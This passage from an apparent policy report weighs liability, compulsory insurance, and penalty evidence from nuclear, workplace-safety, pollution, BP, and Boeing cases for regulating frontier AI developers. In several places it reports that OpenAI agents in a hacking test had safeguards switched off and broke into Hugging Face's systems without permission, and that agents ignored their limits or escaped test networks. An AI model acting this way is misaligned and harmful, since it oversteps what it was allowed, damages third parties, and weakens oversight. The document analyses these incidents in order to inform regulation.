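The practical objection is that experts disagree enormously about the risk. If one expert tells the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 0.5% and another says 0.005%, the extra damages in our example could be $250 billion or $2.5 billion. Weil points out that regulators also have to estimate this risk, and must do it before anyone has seen how the system fails. He's right that a jury would know more. But a regulator can order a sensible precaution without a precise estimate, while a jury has to calculate damages from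 its estimate.

The proposal also depends on warning accidents being fairly likely. If the chance of one were 1% instead of 10%, the extra damages would have to be $2.5 trillion, and the $1 trillion developer would be judgment-proof again. The scheme works fully for that developer only if the chance is at least 2.5%. Weil accepts that rare warnings would be a serious problem, and that a company might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. The EP term is supposed to discourage this.

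A $250 billion bill would also give a developer a very strong reason to hide a warning accident, so the penalties for concealment would have to be even larger.

### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk before any accident. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that chance. Without insurance, the safeguard saves the start-up only $10 million in expected losses, so it isn't worth buying. If the law required $10 billion of cover and an insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $200 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it, so the start-up would buy it.

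It probably wouldn't buy that much insurance voluntarily. Nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that it could never have paid anyway.

Insurance can also make a company less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that insurance tends to improve care when insurers can see what precautions a company takes and adjust the premium. If they can't, the company saves nothing by being careful, and the insurer pays for the accident. An insurer could check fairly easily whether a developer had disconnected its test computers from the internet, but would find it much harder to tell whether managers listened to warnings from their engineers.

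A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, which wouldn't weaken their reasons to take care. But this would shut out poorer companies, including some whose work would be worth the risk. Compulsory insurance can also exclude a useful company that can't afford the premium, so Shavell concluded that the law should sometimes require less than full coverage.

Weil would make the amount of insurance a developer must carry depend on its model's dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy or raise enough capital to self-insure couldn't release the model. He thinks an insurer would be more cautious than a developer whose managers dismiss the danger. An insurer would also have to put a price on that danger, while a regulator only has to grant or refuse a licence.

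But insurers may refuse to cover the largest risks at any price. They normally set premiums from records of past accidents, and no such records exist for an AI catastrophe. They also rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, while a flaw in one widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Gabriel Weil says in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024) that liability policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, or 0.2% of the $5 trillion loss in our example. Nobody could release the model if the law required cover for the full loss, and requiring only $10 billion would leave nearly all of it uninsured.

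Insurers may also charge too little. If several compete for a developer's business, the one that most underestimates the danger can offer the lowest premium. An insurer can be judgment-proof too, so it may care less about losses far larger than its assets. Regulators would have to check that it had the money to pay.

Some insurers are already limiting their exposure to AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies such as those that protect company directors. It applies to claims arising from any use of AI.

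Despite these exclusions, brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm that have occurred so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem. Premiums for ordinary accidents could encourage developers to take ordinary precautions, but would give them little reason to prevent a catastrophe that the policies didn't cover. The punitive damages Weil proposes might not affect premiums, because California and New York generally don't let insurers pay them.

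### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, and limited their liability, since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Private companies wouldn't build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers wouldn't cover the whole risk.

The scheme now has two main layers. The operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance for its site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing above that limit, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims.

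After a serious accident, operators also give up certain legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. No American accident has required the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

Critics call the limit a subsidy because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates differ so much partly because they depend on the probability of a disaster on a scale the United States has never had.

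Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar scheme for AI. Developers would have strict but limited liability for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have, and would have to insure against it. Trout expects insurers to study the causes of such events, monitor developers and even lobby for stricter regulation. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that in October a panel of lawyers and technology experts in Washington also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on Price-Anderson.

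The effect of a liability limit depends on its size relative to the company's assets. For Shavell's utility with $100 million in assets, the nuclear scheme makes more money available for damages than the utility could pay alone. For a developer worth $1 trillion, a $16 billion limit would make far less available than the developer could pay. Our safeguard would then save the developer only $80 million in avoided liability, compared with $5 billion under ordinary strict liability. Copying the nuclear limit could therefore make the largest AI developers less careful.

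Weil objects to the nuclear model for a different reason. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can rely mainly on rules to prevent accidents and on insurance to compensate victims. Nobody has comparable rules for frontier AI, so he wants developers to keep paying for the worst risks, to give them a reason to find better precautions.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would keep the nuclear industry's shared payments but use them for damages that the responsible company couldn't pay. The other frontier developers would have to cover the rest between them, with riskier companies paying more. Lawfare calls this "shared residual liability". Five developers worth $1 trillion each could in theory cover the $5 trillion catastrophe in our example, but the disaster might also destroy much of their value.

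The company that caused the catastrophe would still lose at most $1 trillion, so the arrangement works only if the other four can make it operate more safely. They would have a strong reason to try, as nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. But the proposal suggests estimating risk from measures such as computation and AI revenue. A developer that installed an expensive safeguard without changing those measures would pay the same share.

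### What a victim has to prove

These schemes cost a developer money only if the law would make it pay for the harm. Under negligence law, an American victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and show that it would have prevented the injury. Weil says in the AXRP interview that this will often be hard, because nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system. A court also wouldn't normally consider whether the developer should have built the system at all.

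He may be too pessimistic about accidents like the Hugging Face attack. A lawyer could argue that cutting off the agents' internet access after the first warnings was an obvious precaution. But courts often reject negligence claims over purely financial losses, so a victim with no injury or damaged property might still lose.

Product liability doesn't require proof that anyone at the company was careless, but it does require a defective product. For a faulty design, the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, which brings back much of the difficulty of proving negligence. Product liability also normally applies only to products that a company sells, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that a developer was testing internally.

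American courts apply a stricter rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts dynamite or keeps a tiger, to use the examples in Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, must pay for the harm even after taking reasonable precautions. Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI the same way, but admits that they are unlikely to do so unless persuaded that it is exceptionally dangerous. A state legislature could settle the question by passing a law.

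The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective products. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even without proof that they were careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. EU countries must apply the directive by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

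The directive also removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products. But it mainly protects individuals who suffer death, injury, or damage to personal property or data, so Hugging Face couldn't use it to recover its own business losses. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, which could matter a lot for AI.

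### Liability bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would apply the main federal hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it had reason to know its agent could hack and failed to use reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court for an injunction.

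OpenAI could hardly have claimed that it had no reason to know, since it was testing its agents' hacking ability. Most of the argument would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable, so a case under the bill would still involve the hardest part of a negligence case. The bill would do more about the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. Murphy says it would make the heads of large AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time".

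Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released as a draft on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Third parties are people like the owners of Hugging Face, who had no contract with OpenAI covering the test. A developer's customers, by contrast, may have agreed to bear the losses. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's terms that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

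Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill from March would make contracts that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would allow negligence and strict liability claims against developers. Victims wouldn't have to prove that a safer design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". When a developer and the business using its model were both responsible, a victim could collect the full amount from either, which would help if the business were too small to pay.

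These bills would make it easier to win damages for ordinary accidents, but they wouldn't give a developer more money to pay for a catastrophe.

### The first lawsuit over Hugging Face

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, an ABC report in The Pulse of NH, says the group wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and also wants OpenAI to change development practices it considers unsafe. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

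LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, switched off safeguards that restrict dangerous hacking activity, and then failed to supervise the agents carefully, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Hugging Face, which worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach, isn't part of the case. A company may have commercial reasons not to sue another in its industry.

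LASST first has to show that it can sue over an attack on someone else. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The group says it had to divert staff and resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one could work, but OpenAI can argue that explaining AI dangers is already part of LASST's normal work.

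Private plaintiffs can't win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so a win for LASST wouldn't make OpenAI pay for the harm. A court order could still affect OpenAI more than a small damages award would, because further break-ins could put the company in contempt. If the case gets far enough, LASST could also demand internal records about the warnings OpenAI missed, and those records might help other victims prove negligence.

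## What penalties have achieved in other industries

Officials have so far only opened investigations into the AI break-ins of 2026, so nobody can yet measure whether punishing a developer makes it safer. Factories and paper mills provide much better evidence, and the records of a few large companies show how heavy penalties can fail.

The effect of enforcement is hard to measure. Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident, and injury rates usually fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the inspection's effect.

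### Inspections chosen by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not selected, each in the same industry and region as an inspected one.

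Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that the inspections had cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or pay. Their estimate for sales was much less precise, ranging from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

The researchers counted injuries from compensation claims because employers' own injury logs can be unreliable. Inspectors often make a firm keep better records, so its recorded injuries may rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled. An AI regulator could face the same problem.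 If developers reported twice as many incidents in the first year of strict enforcement, they might have lost control of more models or just reported a larger share of their incidents.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a larger federal study by the same three researchers. It covered 13,251 workplaces with very high injury rates, which OSHA had entered in inspection lotteries between 2001 and 2010. Over four years, workplaces selected for inspection had only 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work than those not selected, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

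That figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it had chosen and, within three years, inspected about a quarter of those it had not chosen. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that an actual inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or around $1,400 for each injury prevented. The paper also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

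These two studies give the most reliable results on enforcement, but they measure the effect of inspections, not of fines alone. An inspector may also explain a hazard that the manager hadn't understood or remind everyone that safety matters, so neither study shows how much of the improvement came from fear of fines.

### A fine that other mills noticed

American paper mills provide better evidence on fines. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large pulp and paper mills, which had to report every month how much of two common pollutants they put into rivers. From 1988 to 1996 the mills broke their limits 423 times, but regulators imposed only 24 fines for these violations, with an average of $48,000.

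In the year after a mill was fined, violations at mills across the state fell by about two-thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. In the second year, the reduction at the other mills shrank to about 27%.

Suppose a state has 20 mills, and 2% of them break their limits in a typical month. That makes nearly five violations a year. If one $48,000 fine cuts the number by two-thirds, it prevents about three violations, most of them at mills that were not fined.

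Shimshack and Ward attribute this to mill managers' uncertainty about how strict regulators were. Local regulators had a lot of discretion over whether to punish a violation, so a fine on a neighbouring mill was good evidence that they were serious. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect. Extra inspections reduced violations, but by less than an extra fine did.

Regulators did not assign these fines at random. A state that starts fining mills may also be getting stricter in other ways, and statistics can only partly correct for that. The mills also measured their own pollution, so some of the improvement could be false reporting. Shimshack and Ward looked for signs of this, such as mills reporting more pollution when an inspector was present, and found none. Employees could go to prison for falsifying a report, so they had a strong reason to be honest even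 when the mill would be fined.

A company's size may also affect how it responds to enforcement. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution at 116 mills, found that plants owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other plants did, and more to other enforcement actions. If that holds for AI, inspections alone may not change how the biggest developers behave.

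### Naming the offender

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local media about employers with serious safety violations, normally only when the penalties came to at least $40,000 (Johnson 2022). An employer facing $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one facing $39,000, but only the first would normally get a press release. Comparing what happened around employers just above and just below the cutoff therefore gives a fairly good measure of the publicity's effect.

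*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that after OSHA issued a press release about one employer's safety violations, other employers complied much better and had fewer injuries. Talking Biz News reports a 73% improvement in compliance. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same result.

Johnson acknowledges in his appendix that compliance can be observed only where inspectors go, and a press release might change where they go. The finding on injuries makes it less likely that such a change explains the whole result.

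Employers seem to have worried mainly about their own workers, who might demand higher pay or leave if they learned their workplace was dangerous. The American Economic Association points out that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect. Neither is much of a problem with AGI developers, since the press covers them closely and their researchers can easily find other jobs. Managers may worry more about losing a researcher who dislikes working for a careless company than about a $1 million fine. But OSHA's press releases described specific violations that an inspector had documented. SB 53's yearly summary won't name any company, so it can't have this effect.

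### Punishment alone or in a mixture

A few good studies can give too favourable a picture, because striking results are easier to publish. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. It sorted the measures against such crime into laws, punitive sanctions such as fines and prison, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these.

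On average, neither laws nor punitive sanctions alone had a significant effect on offending by companies. Regulatory policy did, though not in every kind of study. Only combinations of measures reduced offending consistently.

The paper mills fit the finding about combinations quite well, even though a single fine had such a large effect there. The mills already had clear limits, monthly reports, about one inspection a year and the threat of prison for lying, so each fine added punishment to a system that could detect violations.

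Schell-Busey and colleagues compare their result to "responsive regulation", an approach the criminologist John Braithwaite developed with Ian Ayres. An official starts with advice and warnings, moves on to fines if the company doesn't cooperate, and can close the business as a last resort. Companies take a warning more seriously when they know what penalties can follow. Under SB 53, California can go no further than a $1 million fine for each violation, so it has little to threaten companies with.

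The review by Schell-Busey and colleagues is weaker evidence than the lotteries because it mixes very different offences, countries and research methods. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has low confidence in it. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised it as careful and long overdue but noted that most of its tests had limits.

### Why pollution paid at DuPont

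From 1951 to 2013 DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical also called C8, from its Teflon plant in West Virginia. PFOA doesn't break down in nature and builds up in people's blood. In 1984 DuPont tested the local drinking water and found PFOA in it.

Executives met that May to decide what to do about PFOA. Stopping its use would have put profits of $100 million to $200 million a year at risk. Installing an incinerator to reduce the pollution would have cost $1 million plus another $1 million a year. They did neither, and more than doubled production.

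In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents from later lawsuits to work out whether this made financial sense. The incinerator's total future costs had a present value of $18.8 million in 1984. On cautious assumptions, the pollution did at least $369 million of harm to the health of 70,000 people nearby, so the incinerator was clearly worth buying from society's point of view.

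DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion, but most of it decades later. The table converts each payment to its value in 1984 at 9.8% a year, the rate Shapira and Zingales use. It leaves out the undisclosed amount of a 2001 settlement with one family.

| Year | What DuPont paid for | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Settlement over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
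| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | About $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Federal case over withheld information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | About 3,500 injury lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |

The payments total roughly $100 million in 1984 money. An executive who foresaw all of them would have bought the incinerator only if the chance of getting caught was above about 19%. The delay did more to make pollution profitable than the size of the penalties did. If DuPont had faced the same $1.1 billion immediately, a 2% chance of getting caught would have been enough to justify the incinerator.

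Shapira and Zingales think the executives must have put their chance of getting caught below 19%, though nobody knows what odds the executives had in mind. They argue that the lawsuits succeeded only because several unlikely things happened: a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case, DuPont's own lawyers wrote frank emails, West Virginia's highest court had just recognised a new kind of claim, and the plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a huge health study. This argument is less convincing than the arithmetic, because almost any event looks improbable once someone lists the exact steps that led to it, and the pollution might have come to light in some other way.

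There is better evidence that chemical companies expected to get away with not reporting chemical risks. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered reduced penalties for overdue reports. Companies sent in 11,000, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

DuPont also avoided learning things it might have to report. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of PFOA further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A larger fine could have made them more reluctant to investigate, which is why Shapira and Zingales prefer reforms that help reveal what companies know. They would pay whistleblowers and change the rules on interest so that companies gain less from delay.

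### When a bad reputation costs more than the fine

DuPont cared about its public image, and people inside the company warned in memos that PFOA could damage it. But by the time the press became interested in 2003, 19 of the 29 people on the board in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no sign that the scandal hurt the careers of the others. In 2015 DuPont moved the business that had used PFOA into a separate company, Chemours, and referred reporters' questions to it.

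The finance scholar Jonathan Karpoff and his co-authors have measured how much companies lose when their reputations suffer. They start with the fall in a company's share price when its misconduct becomes known. Suppose a company loses $1 billion in value after admitting that it inflated its profits. If $250 million of that value came from the false profits and investors expect $100 million in fines and damages, the other $650 million is the cost of lost trust, as investors expect the company to sell less and pay more to borrow.

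Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin applied this method in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) to 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for false accounts. The legal penalties averaged $23.5 million, and the losses from damaged reputation were more than seven times as large.

In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that polluters, by contrast, lost market value about equal to their legal costs, which left little or no loss to attribute to damaged reputation. Investors who have read a company's false accounts will doubt the next set, but customers who buy a frying pan are no worse off if the factory polluted a river, and they may never hear about it.

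The victims of the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach weren't paying OpenAI for the agents that broke in, so, like victims of pollution, they had no business to take elsewhere. But companies buy OpenAI's agents to work on their own computers, and an agent that ignores its limits in a test might also do so at a bank. OpenAI's reputation could therefore suffer more than DuPont's did, at least when a failure reveals a problem with the product. There is little sign of such damage so far, as OpenAI's reported revenue was still rising in September.

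### BP's $65 billion accident

Penalties failed to prevent the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and the reason can't be that they were late or unlikely. On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP's market value halved within about ten weeks of the explosion. The company pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes in 2012, agreed to a $20.8 billion civil settlement in 2015, and by early 2018 put its total costs at about $65 billion.

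On the morning of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP sent home a crew who could have tested the cement meant to seal the well. According to congressional investigators, the test would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to 12 hours. The rig cost roughly $1 million a day, so skipping the test saved BP up to about $628,000. The test might not have found the fault, but it was worth paying for if it cut the chance of a $65 billion disaster by at least one in 100,000.

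So BP, unlike DuPont, made a decision that was bad even from a selfish point of view. Its engineers were behind schedule and over budget, and they don't seem to have thought that a disaster was a real possibility. A penalty can't deter people from taking a risk they don't see. The law had also led companies to expect a smaller bill by capping an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million on top of clean-up costs, with exceptions such as gross negligence. BP agreed not to rely on the cap.

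Earlier penalties had not fixed BP's safety problems before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. BP paid a $50 million criminal fine, which was less than a day's profit, and in 2009 OSHA proposed another $87 million because the company hadn't made all the repairs it had promised. An independent panel concluded that BP had paid too much attention to personal injuries, such as falls, and too little to the risk of explosions. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives were visiting the rig to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious personal injury. AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a low number of small incidents as proof that they had controlled the largest risk.

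After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the government split up the agency responsible for offshore safety because it had also collected royalties from the oil companies. The new regulator required operators to have a safety management system and have it audited. Oil companies built equipment that could cap a leaking deep-sea well within weeks. But nobody went to prison for the accident, Congress never passed a broad offshore safety law, and regulators have raised the liability cap only for inflation, to about $168 million in 2023. No American offshore spill since has come close in size, but none before 2010 had been as large either, so the record doesn't show that the changes worked.

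### Boeing, a company too important to ruin

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

In January 2021 prosecutors agreed not to take Boeing to trial if it kept to the terms of a settlement for three years. Boeing promised to pay $2.5 billion, but most of this was compensation for airlines. The fine was only $243.6 million, less than a day of Boeing's revenue in 2018. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost the company much more, nearly $19 billion by its own estimate in early 2020.

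Two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. In May 2024 the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement because it had not set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department settled for $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending without a conviction, and the judge reluctantly dismissed the case that November.

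A felony conviction can bar a company from government contracts. Boeing earned more than a third of its revenue from the US government in 2023, and it is one of the world's two large makers of airliners. A ban would also have harmed the air force and the airlines, so Boeing had little reason to expect one. Airlines couldn't easily punish Boeing by switching to Airbus either, because Airbus already had years of orders to fill.

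The FAA could penalize Boeing without destroying it. After the panel blew out, it stopped the company from raising production of the 737 MAX above 38 aircraft a month, and kept that limit until October 2025. It later proposed a $3.1 million fine for safety violations around that time. If an aircraft sells for $50 million, a limit that prevents one delivery a month delays $600 million of revenue a year. The limit also directly slowed the hurried work that inspectors were worried about.

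The Boeing case doesn't prove that repeated fines fail, because the missing bolts had nothing to do with deceiving the FAA, and the company might have been more careless without the first case. But a government that depends on a company will hesitate to carry out its harshest threats. If American officials come to rely on one AI developer for national defence, they may hesitate to suspend it for long or dissolve it. A limit on the computing power it could use for new training runs would be closer to the FAA's cap on Boeing's production.

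### What carries over to AGI developers

AGI developers most resemble the paper mills in their uncertainty about regulators. No developer yet knows how strictly California will enforce SB 53, so a first successful case could influence all of them, even if the fine were small. There are far fewer developers than mills, but each has lawyers who would study the ruling. The effect could fade within two years, as it did among the mills, unless more cases followed.

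Only some of a developer's duties arise often enough to be breached as frequently as the mills' were. Developers publish reports with every major release and owe California summaries every three months, so officials will have regular chances to catch and punish a missing document. These duties also cost little to obey, as the mills' did, since a mill manager could usually avoid a violation with better maintenance. A developer that wants to release a model a month before its rivals has much more to gain, and a fine the size of the mills' would hardly affect its decision.

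Regulators can rely less on visible harm with AI than they can in other industries. Injured workers file claims, and inspectors can test a river for pollution, but the only evidence that an AI agent has escaped may be in the developer's own records. DuPont's knowledge of the chemical PFOA was once confined to company files in the same way. It took 17 years from DuPont's decision to keep using PFOA to its first settlement with a victim. AI cases will probably surface faster, because outside researchers and other companies can sometimes trace an agent.

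The reductions in workplace injuries also came from enforcing precautions that people already understood, such as guards on saws. Officials have far fewer such precautions to enforce for frontier models.

The small number of developers will also make it hard to learn whether penalties work. Suppose five companies have 20 reportable incidents a year between them. If a new law were as effective as Cal/OSHA's inspections, it would prevent about two. Chance alone could easily move the total up or down by four or five, and better reporting could hide the improvement altogether. Officials may have to judge a penalty by whether it led to specific repairs, such as securing a test network so that agents can no longer leave it, because they would need many years of accident counts to tell whether the penalty had reduced accidents.
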